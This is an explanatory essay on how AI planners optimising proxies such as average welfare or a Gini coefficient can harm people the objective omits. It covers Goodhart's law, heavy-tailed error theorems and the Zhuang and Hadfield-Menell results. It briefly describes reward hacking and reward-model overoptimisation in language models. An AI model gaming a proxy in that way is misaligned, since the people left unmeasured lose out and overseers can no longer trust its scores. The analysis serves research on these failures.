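# Proxy objectives in AI systems that manage societies: how pursuing stability, equality or less suffering can sacrifice people

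## What it means to give an AI system a social goal

A social goal is an aim for a whole population, such as safer streets, a fairer spread of income or less suffering. Governments, charities and companies have long pursued such goals through officials and rules, and some now hand part of the work to AI systems. Because a computer compares options by number, someone has to choose a number to represent the goal. That number can improve while some of the people it covers do badly.

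The *intended goal* is what the people who set the task want for the population, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that the system has to improve instead. For example, a count of reported crimes is a proxy for safety. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, treat GDP per capita and reported life satisfaction as imperfect proxies for the long-run flourishing of the human species. They add that humanity doesn't know its own goals exactly, so the intended goal is unclear even before anyone tries to measure it.

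*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) gives a more everyday example. A school receives money to help students pass an exam that they need for graduation. It trains a model on past participants to predict which students the help will work for, and admits new students based on those predictions. But the number of successes doesn't reflect who gets the help or how much passing would matter to each student. When places are limited, students who are good at appearing qualified can displace the others. A student who the model predicts will fail even with help may get none, however badly she needs it.

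A *planner* is any AI system that sets rules for a population or divides resources or burdens among its members. The word comes from welfare economics, where the "social planner" is a real or fictitious entity that represents society's preferences and decides how much weight each person's welfare gets. An AI system can be a planner without representing anyone's preferences.

Most planners that researchers have built so far run simulated economies. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained one to set tax rates for simulated workers. The simulator in *TaxAI* (2023) lets a designer choose the government's goal, such as the lowest inequality or the largest total household utility (economists' word for how well off someone is). *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model to set taxes. Outside the laboratory, public agencies use scoring systems to rank or flag the people they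 deal with. Researchers have also begun to ask general-purpose language models to allocate things directly. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), Shi, Ma and colleagues had 20 models hand out work to a simulated community. None of these systems runs a society, though the ones public agencies use do affect real people.

### Misspecification and optimisation pressure

*Misspecification* is any difference between the objective a system receives and the intended goal. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, split delegation into steps, which helps to show where the difference arises. First, the person or body that delegates has to work out what it wants. Second, it has to convey that to the system. Third, the system has to turn it into the right actions. A council that asks for fewer complaints when it wants fewer reasons to complain has failed at the first step. A council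 that tells a system to make residents happy has a problem with the second, because happiness could mean pleasure or satisfaction with life as a whole. If the objective was right but the system took the wrong actions, the fault lies in implementation, not specification.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put this in symbols. They write $r^*$ for the true objective, $\tilde r$ for the proxy, and define the proxy gap as

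$$\Delta = r^* - \tilde r$$

Their definition of misspecification is narrower than the one above, covering only proxies that rank the options differently from the true objective. If a proxy scored every policy at exactly half its true value, the gap between the proxy and the true value would be large, but the planner would still pick the right policy every time. The size of the gap therefore matters less than whether it changes the ranking, and especially whether it changes which option ranks first.

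Language models are trained on a proxy before anyone gives them a social goal. In the standard method, as Wang and colleagues describe it, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A language model used as a planner therefore has a proxy from its training as well as the one in its instructions.

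*Optimisation pressure* is how widely and how hard a system searches for options that score well on the proxy. An official who compares three draft budgets applies very little. Zheng and colleagues point out that simulation lets them compare millions of economic designs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) models pressure as selection, keeping only the options whose proxy scores are in the top share $\alpha$ and then shrinking $\alpha$ towards zero. Setting $\alpha$ to one half removes only the worse-scoring half of the options, while setting it to one in a million leaves only options that score extremely well on the proxy. How well those options serve the intended goal remains unknown.

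*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the shared finding of earlier work in this area: the gap widens with pressure, and it is a property of the proxy and not of the optimiser's intent. Two planners with an identical proxy can thus end up treating the same people quite differently, just because one of them searches harder, and neither needs any ill will. (Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, is the usual name for the general pattern.)

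### One score for everybody

A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns the welfare of every individual into one score for the whole society. Someone using it works out how well off each person would be under each policy, applies the rule, and chooses the policy with the highest score. Whether the function is the goal or a proxy depends on who uses it. The sum of everyone's welfare, for example, is the goal itself for someone who believes that total welfare is what matters, but a proxy for a council that just wants a decent town.

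An invented town makes the differences easier to see. Ten people live there, and their welfare, in made-up points, is

1, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9.

This assumes that somebody has measured welfare correctly and that a point means the same for one resident as for another. Rosenfeld and Xu list the need to compare utility between individuals among the criticisms of welfare economics, and every planner has to make such comparisons.

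The simplest social welfare function is the sum, which economists call utilitarian or Benthamite:

$$1+3+5+6+6+7+7+8+8+9 = 60$$

The average divides this by the number of residents, $60/10 = 6.0$. As long as the population stays fixed, the sum and the average always rank policies the same way. They can part company only when a policy changes how many residents there are. A quite different function looks at nobody but the worst-off person. Economists call it Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, or maximin, and for this town it gives

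$$\min(1, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9) = 1$$

The sum and the worst-off level are both weighted sums, $\sum_i \omega_i u_i$, where $u_i$ is the welfare of resident $i$ and $\omega_i$ is the weight it gets. The sum gives everyone a weight of one, so a point of welfare counts as much for the resident at 9 as for the resident at 1. The worst-off rule gives a weight of one to the resident at 1 and zero to the other nine, so their welfare doesn't affect the score unless one of them drops below her. Rosenfeld and Xu insist that even equal weights aren't neutral, since they too express a judgement about how value should be distributed.

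One function in between is the Nash function, which multiplies all the welfare levels and takes the tenth root (for ten people). The result here is about 5.2, which is lower than the average because small values lower a product more than they lower a sum.

Each of these measures reduces ten numbers to one, so many different towns share a score. A town with all ten residents at 6 would also average 6.0, and a planner that sees only the average can't tell the two towns apart. Wang and colleagues observe the same thing in AI training, where a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same reward because the evaluator has discarded whatever distinguished them.

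### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient picks up the difference that the average misses. It is 0 when all have the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It measures how unevenly people share something and not how much of it there is: a town with everyone at 1 and a town with everyone at 9 both have a coefficient of 0. For $N$ people with amounts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the formula that Zheng and colleagues use is

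$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2N\sum_{i} x_i}$$

To get the top of the fraction, take each resident in turn and add up the distances to everybody else. For the resident at 1 that is 2+4+5+5+6+6+7+7+8 = 50. The whole town looks like this:

| Resident's welfare | Sum of distances to the other nine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 34 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 18 |
| 7 | 18 |
| 7 | 18 |
| 8 | 22 |
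| 8 | 22 |
| 9 | 30 |
| **Total** | **252** |

The bottom of the fraction is $2 \times 10 \times 60 = 1200$, and so

$$G = \frac{252}{1200} = 0.21$$

A more intuitive calculation gives the same figure. The double sum covers 100 pairings, including each resident paired with herself at distance zero, so the average distance is 2.52 points. Dividing this by the average welfare of 6.0 gives 0.42, and halving that gives 0.21. The halving keeps the index from going above 1. Shi and colleagues write the formula this way, with the mean in the denominator.

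Two technicalities matter when comparing published figures. For $N$ people, the coefficient's maximum is $(N-1)/N$, so with ten people it can't exceed 0.9. Zheng and colleagues correct for this by multiplying by $N/(N-1)$, which would raise the town's 0.21 to 0.23. Also, economists normally compute the coefficient on income or wealth. Applying it to welfare requires a scale on which zero means no welfare at all, because adding the same number of points to everyone would lower the coefficient even though the gaps between people stayed the same.

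The table also shows that one person can have a large effect on the coefficient. The pairings that involve the resident at 1 account for 100 of the 252 points, about 40% of the total. A planner that has to lower the coefficient could do so considerably by doing something about her, and the formula does not specify what that should be.

### Four failures that look alike

Suppose the town puts a planner in charge of home-care hours, and the resident at number 1 gets none. This could have happened in at least four ways, all of which would look the same to her.

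The planner may have malfunctioned, perhaps by mixing up two addresses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, calls this kind of failure a mistake. Its example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Or someone may have misused the planner. An official with a grudge, for instance, may have told it to cut her off. The paper defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent.

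The planner may instead have competently pursued a bad proxy. The council asked for the largest rise in average welfare per hour of care, and because she needs many hours, the planner gave them to other people. The councillors are appalled when they find out. In the remaining case, the councillors accept the outcome because they wanted the largest total and knew that someone like her might lose by it. The planner achieved their goal, but she and others reject that goal.

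Korinek and Balwit illustrate these last two cases with two versions of one example. An engineer builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. In one version he is dismayed, and in the other he learns of the effect and doesn't change course. The model and its effects could be the same in both versions even though the engineer wanted different things, so inspecting the software can't always settle which failure has occurred. Someone also has to ask what the operator wanted and watch what the operator does once the harm is known.

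The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies for mistakes, and a more capable planner would mix up fewer addresses. But if the proxy is bad, a more capable planner may well make things worse, because it searches harder for plans that score well on that proxy. Restricting access helps against the official with a grudge, but not against a proxy that the whole council approved. When the council really wants the largest total, measuring the total more accurately only helps it leave the resident out more reliably.

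These cases don't fit neatly into published lists of AI risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "misalignment" for harm that arises despite good human intentions, which fits the bad proxy fairly well. Shah and colleagues use the word only for a system that *knowingly* causes harm against the developer's intent, so the planner with the bad proxy could count as misaligned or as mistaken, depending on how broadly one interprets "knowingly" (they interpret it very broadly). A council that builds its own planner and gets exactly what it wants is even harder to classify, because their categories depend on the developer's intent. They say the categories are not exhaustive.

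### Aligned with the operator or with society

Korinek and Balwit's main distinction is between direct and social alignment. *Direct alignment* means that an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever that does to anybody else. *Social alignment* means that it pursues goals consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference between the two lies in externalities, which are effects on people who never agreed to them and aren't compensated.

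The malfunction and the bad proxy are failures of direct alignment, since the council didn't get what it wanted. In their example of the same kind of failure, a developer who wants a résumé-screening system free of racial bias removes race from the training data, but the system infers it from names, addresses and schools. The rejected goal is a success of direct alignment but a failure of social alignment. Misuse can be too, if the official with the grudge operates the system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think approaches without this drawback are possible in principle. They have far more powerful systems in mind than a home-care planner, but the same reasoning applies, because how well a reliably obedient tool serves the residents depends on its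 operator.

Korinek and Balwit describe the ideal conditions under which the two kinds of alignment would coincide: society itself operates the system and has a complete ranking of all the relevant choices. Real governments meet neither condition. In Korinek and Balwit's account, even a perfectly altruistic operator becomes a dictator if it misreads what society prefers. A complete ranking may also not exist. If three voters rank three policies as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no policy is best by majority vote. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, given a few modest-looking conditions, the only method of combining individual rankings that always avoids this kind of problem is to let one person decide everything.

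Korinek and Balwit fall back on a partial ranking. Society may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about how B and C compare. A system is then socially aligned if it never contradicts the agreed part of the ranking, and the rest remains a matter for politics. To enlarge the agreed part, they suggest requiring only near-universal agreement.

That relaxation looks risky for whoever bears the losses. In a town of ten, nine residents, a very high level of agreement, can back a policy whose harm falls entirely on the tenth. Korinek and Balwit offer a partial answer in rights, which secure certain entitlements for each person and leave other choices open. Much then depends on how the planner treats a right. A right that limits what the planner may choose protects the resident at 1 whatever happens to the average. If the right is instead one more penalty to weigh in the social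 welfare function, her protection is only as strong as the penalty is large, and Korinek and Balwit concede that desirable weights of this sort are difficult to determine.

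## Goodhart's law and the four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but couldn't do so directly, so many set targets for the money supply instead. There are several measures of money, depending on which bank deposits are included, and each central bank tended to choose the one that had moved most steadily with incomes and hence with prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had targeted.

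He told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. By his own account, this was a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In the paper, which Goodhart (1984) reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management*, he called Britain's experience with its new monetary policy "troublesome and at times unhappy". The law applies to real regularities as well as chance patterns in the data. As Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, a real regularity can still depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data.

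The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. He presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that he arguably made the point before Goodhart.

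The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", appears in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper *'Improving ratings'*, about audits of British universities. These audits examined a university's provision for education more than the education itself. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the wording and Strathern with making it popular.

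Goodhart gives two reasons why targets fail. People change their behaviour to meet them. The authorities that set them want to show success, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others. A council with an AI planner in charge of home care would have the same motive not to examine a good score closely.

### The four variants and their remedies

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. They define them with small mathematical models and don't match them with remedies, but the definitions largely determine which remedies would help.

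*Regressional Goodhart* affects every imperfect measure. If a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, the highest-scoring options tend to be good ones that were also lucky, so their real value is predictably lower than their scores. The noise can also have causes other than luck. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study of medical records in which the best predictors of a stroke included accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy. The records showed who had seen a doctor, had the right tests and received the billing code for a stroke, so the model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care. A planner that allocated stroke prevention by this score would pass over people who can't afford to see a doctor or can't take time off work.

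The remedy is to measure better and to discount high scores in proportion to the noise. Repeating the measurement helps if the errors are random. But medical records would miss the same people every time, so someone would have to go and examine the people who never visit a clinic.

With *extremal Goodhart*, the proxy tracks the goal well in the range people have observed, but selecting on the proxy leads outside that range. Suppose hospitals keep patients for five to eight days after an operation, and patients recover better where stays are shorter because those hospitals are better organised. A planner that cuts stays to one day has no evidence about stays that short and will send people home too early. Its model may be too simple, or the relationship may change at some boundary. More data from ordinary hospitals might fix an oversimplified model, but they can't show what happens past a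 boundary that no hospital has crossed. The planner should shorten stays in small steps, and someone should check recovery itself at each step.

*Causal Goodhart* arises when the planner's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. In a hypothetical town, children with library cards read better than the others, mostly because parents who read sign their children up. The planner issues every child a card, but nobody reads any better, and having a card no longer shows which children need help. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even when the planner knows the original relationship perfectly. Acting on a cause that the goal and the proxy share can also weaken the link. In their example, two test scores correlate partly because some students are good at taking tests, and training everyone in that skill weakens the correlation. The remedy is to find out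 what causes what, and to run a trial that measures reading directly before giving cards to the whole town.

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves other people with goals of their own. Thomas and Uminsky describe how English hospitals responded to emergency department waiting-time targets in the 2000s. Some cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room, kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Cheating can also harm people who don't cheat. When American teachers altered their students' test scores, honest teachers who taught the same students the following year could seem to have made them worse, and some lost their jobs.

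To guard against this variant, a measure should include data that the people it judges don't control, which is why the patient survey was so useful. Thomas and Uminsky also recommend using many metrics, because several are harder to game than one, and they warn against combining them into a single score. An AI planner can't easily follow that warning, because it needs one score to rank its options, and the combined score is a new proxy that people can game.

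The variants often occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with another. For instance, counting library cards more accurately wouldn't have improved literacy.

### How much a high score is worth

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how far the damage can go. They write the proxy $M$ as the goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi$$

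The error is the proxy gap of the previous section with its sign reversed. Let the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero, independently of each other and with equal variance. A high score is then as likely to come from one as from the other, and by symmetry

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{2}$$

A policy that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 8 has an expected true value of 4. Both scores are higher than the expected value, but choosing the policy with the higher score is still right. If the error had only a quarter of the goal's variance, the expected true value would be 80% of the score.

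This reassuring result depends on the *tail* of the error, which is how quickly the probability falls as errors get larger. If a good option ($G=1$) and a worthless one ($G=0$) have the same proxy score $m$, the error is $m-1$ for the good option and $m$ for the worthless one. The table gives the ratio of the probability densities at these two errors when the error is normal with variance 1, exponential with rate 1, or follows a power law whose density falls as $x^{-3.5}$.

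| Proxy score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 10 | about 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | about $10^{43}$ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

If errors in the score are normally distributed, the higher the score, the stronger the evidence that the option is good. With exponential errors, the evidence stops getting stronger as the score rises. With power-law errors, it weakens to almost nothing, because an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so we can learn very little about an option from a score of 100.

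El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the corresponding results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the error follows an exponential distribution, stronger selection raises the expected goal for a while, then neither helps nor harms. They call this a *weak* Goodhart effect. When the error follows a power law, the expected goal rises and then falls, which they call a *strong* effect. In the limit it returns to one half, its average before any selection, so a planner that searched millions of options would do no better than one that picked at random.

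Beyond a certain point, the worse options that pass selection can even score higher on average than the better ones. Worse options need larger errors to pass the threshold, and with a power law, the expected overshoot grows with the required error. If the threshold is 10 and the exponent is 3.5 as before, the worthless options that pass score about 16.7 on average, while the good ones score 16.

How soon this begins depends on the correlation between proxy and goal before selection. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few social indicators can come close to. But the guide overstates the danger when good outcomes can also be extreme. In one of their examples, the goal also has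 a power-law tail, and the harmful effect appears only at around the top one in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy remains excellent however hard the planner searches.

They also simulated recommendation algorithms for a user whose tastes shift with exposure, and scored each algorithm with a measure that underestimated the shift. Over 100,000 random algorithms, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Yet the algorithm that scored highest on the measure gave a satisfaction of only 986, less than 2% of the 56,539 that the best available algorithm would have given. They consider the example suggestive but not compelling, which seems right for such a simple model.

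### Errors that depend on the goal

The theorems so far have assumed that the error is independent of the goal, which is often false for social measures. For example, people in a frightened neighbourhood may report fewer crimes, so crime records overstate safety most in the least safe areas.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption. For normal variables, let $a$ be the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance, which is negative when the error tends to be high where the goal is low. The expected goal is then approximately

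$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m$$

once the planner selects only options that score above a high threshold $m$. Equal variances and zero covariance give one half again. Their result requires the goal to vary more than the error, and this condition does a lot of work. Suppose neighbourhoods differ a lot in real safety and less in underreporting, with $a=4$, $b=1$ and $c=-1.5$. The coefficient is 1.25, and the records are a fine guide. Now swap the variances, so that neighbourhoods differ mainly in how much crime goes unreported. The coefficient becomes −0.25, and the neighbourhoods that look safest are on average more dangerous than the rest. No heavy tail is necessary for that.

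When the condition holds, the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter, even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected options drops to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*. They also construct a harmful case, in which the goal has a light tail, the error has a heavy tail, and large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. The expected goal then falls towards zero, its minimum, as selection gets stricter. When the error depends on the goal in this way, a lighter error tail can make the outcome worse. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter if the error's density falls as $x^{-3}$, but to an eighth if it falls as $x^{-4}$.

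El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for any case in which further selection does harm, whereas Majka and El-Mhamdi use it only when the goal falls to its minimum. The comparison below applies both sets of definitions to the main cases.

| Goal and error | Expected goal as selection hardens | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, goal varies more | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
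| Bounded goal, independent exponential error | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then falls back to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential goal, power-law error that is large where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Strong | Strong |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the goal has no minimum, its expected value can fall without limit, even if the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal. It is enough for the error's tail to be thickest where the goal is worst. An analyst who checked the proxy's average accuracy for both good and bad outcomes would find nothing wrong.

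### Over-optimisation of learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this kind of curve for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they let one fixed reward model play the part of the humans. They used its judgements to train other reward models as proxies, and then optimised a language model against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The score from the stand-in for humans first rose and then fell. For the keep-the-best method it followed

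$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, which made the curves fairly predictable within the experiment.

These models are now several generations old, and a reward model is only a stand-in for a person. Later work has focused on how often extreme rewards and errors occur. Developers commonly penalise a language model for moving far from its starting point, to try to prevent *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the proxy while serving the intended goal badly. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 proof by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that this penalty can fail. If the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are relatively likely, there is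 always some policy with an enormous proxy reward, a low penalty and a low true reward. Kwa and colleagues also examined existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, so those models may not have had this problem.

### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* claims that nobody can identify the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm, because finding it requires knowing the distribution of the error, and that can't be known when the true goal can't be expressed mathematically. It adds that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because the error can grow along any dimension that the proxy doesn't constrain.

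People can often judge an outcome that they couldn't have defined, so they can sometimes find a proxy's error even when nobody can write the goal down. The survey of English patients revealed a large error without any formula for good care, and Gao and colleagues could fit their curve because they had a second source of judgements to compare with the proxy.

But the claim is more plausible for extreme policies, which matter most. Checking a thousand ordinary policies reveals little about the one in a million that a planner will pick. Inspecting that policy on paper would catch some disasters, but not effects that appear only once it is in force and people respond to it. So a weaker version of the claim seems right, namely that checks can narrow down where the breaking point lies and may reveal that a system has passed it, but can't locate it with certainty beforehand.

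The idea that the strong regime is the default has less support. It rests on theorems about particular distributions, as the paper acknowledges, and the light tails in existing reward models count somewhat against it. The paper proposes limiting optimisation and leaving a safety margin, but by its own premise nobody knows the point where optimisation becomes harmful, so it's hard to say how wide the margin should be.

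### When a proxy stays safe to use

The first requirement is that no option can earn a very high score through error alone. Averaging several proxies, which Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest exploring, reduces ordinary noise but does less about rare, huge errors. Suppose each of three measures greatly overrates one option in a thousand, independently of the others. About three options in a thousand will then have an inflated average. If the planner instead uses the middle of the three scores, an option's score will be inflated only if at least two measures overrate it, which happens for about three options in a million. Using the middle score helps less if all three measures draw on the same records and miss the same people.

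The proxy's error also mustn't be largest where the goal is furthest from being met. To check this, someone has to look for people and places that score well on the proxy but are doing badly, because its overall accuracy won't reveal them. The planner also has to stay within the range where people have compared the proxy with the goal. Its decisions change how people behave, so the comparison has to be repeated after deployment, using data that neither the planner nor the people being assessed control.

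Even a proxy that meets all these conditions is safe only for the goal as a whole. If that goal is the total welfare of the ten-person town, the total can keep rising while the welfare of the resident at 1 falls to 0.

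## Why people the objective leaves out tend to lose

The resident at 1 at least counts towards the total. Other people may not be counted at all, because they have no phone for the survey, no fixed address or no file with the agency. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives a mathematical reason to expect that such people will end up with as little as possible, even though nobody has told the planner to harm them and their misery does not in itself raise the total.

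### Attributes, costs and lower bounds

Their model describes the world by a list of $L$ numbers, which they call attributes. People want more of every attribute, so true utility $U$ rises with each one. Resources are limited, so the model includes a cost function $C$ that also rises with each attribute, and a state of the world $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$. Each attribute has a lower bound, the worst level it can reach.

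The person in charge can't write down everything she cares about, so she gives the AI system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world step by step, staying within the feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go. It can otherwise take any route.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the same model, Neth suggests letting each attribute represent a different person's well-being. True utility is then a social welfare function, and if an attribute is omitted, that person's well-being has no effect on the planner's score.

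### Two residents, one of them measured

Let $a$ and $b$ be the welfare of residents A and B. The council wants the largest total, $a+b$. The town's resources limit it to $a^2+b^2 \le 100$, so each extra point of welfare for a person takes more resources than the last. Neither person's welfare can fall below 0, and both start at 6. The council measures only A's welfare, so the planner's proxy is $a$.

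At the start the squares add up to 72, so the town has resources to spare. If the planner uses these first, A rises to 8, B stays at 6, and the total goes from 12 to 14. The best possible total is only slightly higher, at 14.1, with both residents at about 7.07. If the council stopped here, it would have good reason to be pleased with its proxy. But A's welfare can still rise, and any further gain for A must now come at B's expense.

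| A | B | Total | B's loss per further point for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 | 2.1 |
| 9.5 | 3.1 | 12.6 | 3.0 |
| 9.9 | 1.4 | 11.3 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | |

The total doesn't fall below its starting level until A passes 9.74. By then A has received 94% of her eventual improvement and B has lost 62% of what she had, so a council that watches only the total is warned very late.

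If the council guarantees B a welfare of 5, the planner has to stop when A reaches about 8.7, for a total of about 13.7. The guarantee leaves A 1.3 points worse off than she would otherwise have been, and B 5 points better off.

The planner might also take more from B than it needs to, because nothing in the basic model makes it use spare resources first or give A everything it takes from B. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in the worst case, a system takes an enormous amount from an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one, which still raises the proxy. The best the person in charge can do with such a system is switch it off immediately.

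### Why every omitted attribute ends at its minimum

B's fall to 0 doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove (Theorem 1) that if the process settles at some state, every attribute the objective omits is at its lower bound there.

Suppose the process has settled while B still has slightly more than the minimum. Providing her welfare takes resources, so reducing it slightly frees some of them. Because the resources required change smoothly with welfare, the freed resources are enough to improve A's welfare at least slightly, which makes the new state feasible. A's gain raises the proxy score and B's loss doesn't affect it, so the new state scores higher than the old one. The old state therefore wasn't the highest-scoring one, which contradicts the assumption that the process had settled there. So B must be at the minimum when the process settles.

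This argument doesn't use true utility, so the result holds whatever the council really wants. It is enough that B's welfare uses up something the planner could spend on A, even if A and B aren't rivals.

This last condition often fails for people. If B bakes A's bread, the planner can't ruin B without hurting A, so it will keep B well enough to bake. If the planner keeps the air clean for A, B breathes it too. The theorem applies most directly to people whose needs are expensive and who contribute little to anything the planner measures, such as a bedridden resident who relies on home care.

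The lower bound also depends on what the planner controls. A planner that allocates only home-care hours can cut a resident's hours to zero, but it can't take away her pension or her family. Neth agrees that a lack of control might prevent the worst result, but he thinks it unwise to rely on this.

### When the total falls too

Theorem 1 is about B, and what happens to the council's goal is a separate matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell address it in Theorem 2, which depends on the set of states that are affordable and reach at least some level $u$ of true utility:

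$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

Their condition is that this set must be *compact* for every $u$, meaning that it includes its own edge and doesn't go on forever in any direction. Loosely speaking, changing the world too much in any direction either takes more resources than are available or leads to a result worse than $u$. If the condition holds, then for any level $u$, however terrible, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes true utility to $u$ or below, provided that the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some $u$, there is a proxy for which this fall isn't guaranteed.

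The reasoning resembles the first proof. In a compact set of acceptable states, one state has the highest proxy score. From that state, the planner can lower an omitted attribute further to raise a measured one, as long as the omitted attribute is still above its lower bound. The resulting state scores higher than every acceptable state, so a planner that maximizes the proxy must end up outside the acceptable set.

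Neth illustrates this with the constraint $2^a + 2^b \le 20$. The circle used for A and B wouldn't work here, because squares start rising again below zero. Under Neth's constraint, A can't get above about 4.32 however little B has, while B can in principle fall without limit. Both start at 2, for a total of 4, and the planner maximises $a$.

| Lowest level B can reach | A ends at | Total at the end |
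|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.7 |

### Neth's objections

The top row of that table illustrates Neth's first objection, which is that Theorem 2 establishes only that optimisation would be disastrous if things could get bad enough, and they may not be able to. The compactness condition holds and the planner ignores B completely, yet the total rises from 4 to 4.25. The lower bound keeps the total from falling in this example, but B still drops from 2 to 0.

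Neth's second objection is that compactness excludes reasonable utility functions. Suppose there is a limit to how bad a society can be. If $u$ is set at that limit, every feasible state counts as acceptable. Since the definition ignores the lower bounds, the set of these states has no lower limit and isn't compact. Neth's example is an S-shaped function that maps every total to a value between 0 and 1. It ranks the states in the same order as the totals do, and the planner treats B the same way, but the compactness condition now fails.

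Neth is right that the condition in Theorem 2 is in the wrong place if the concern is ordinary harm, as it is for most people who worry about proxies. The condition does suit the theorem's conclusion that harm can grow without limit, because it excludes scales with a worst value, on which unlimited growth is impossible.

The third objection is that not every proxy leaves people out. A council might include everyone but give them the wrong weights, or it might measure something else that it believes is correlated with its goal. Theorem 1 covers the second kind of proxy, since its proof requires only that the proxy rise with whatever it measures, but it doesn't cover wrong weights.

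### Two weaker conditions

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state where true utility is at its maximum, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy leaves all omitted attributes at their minimum, so under this condition it can't produce the best state. *Actual Balance*, which is stronger, holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state that puts it at the minimum is worse than today. In that case, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

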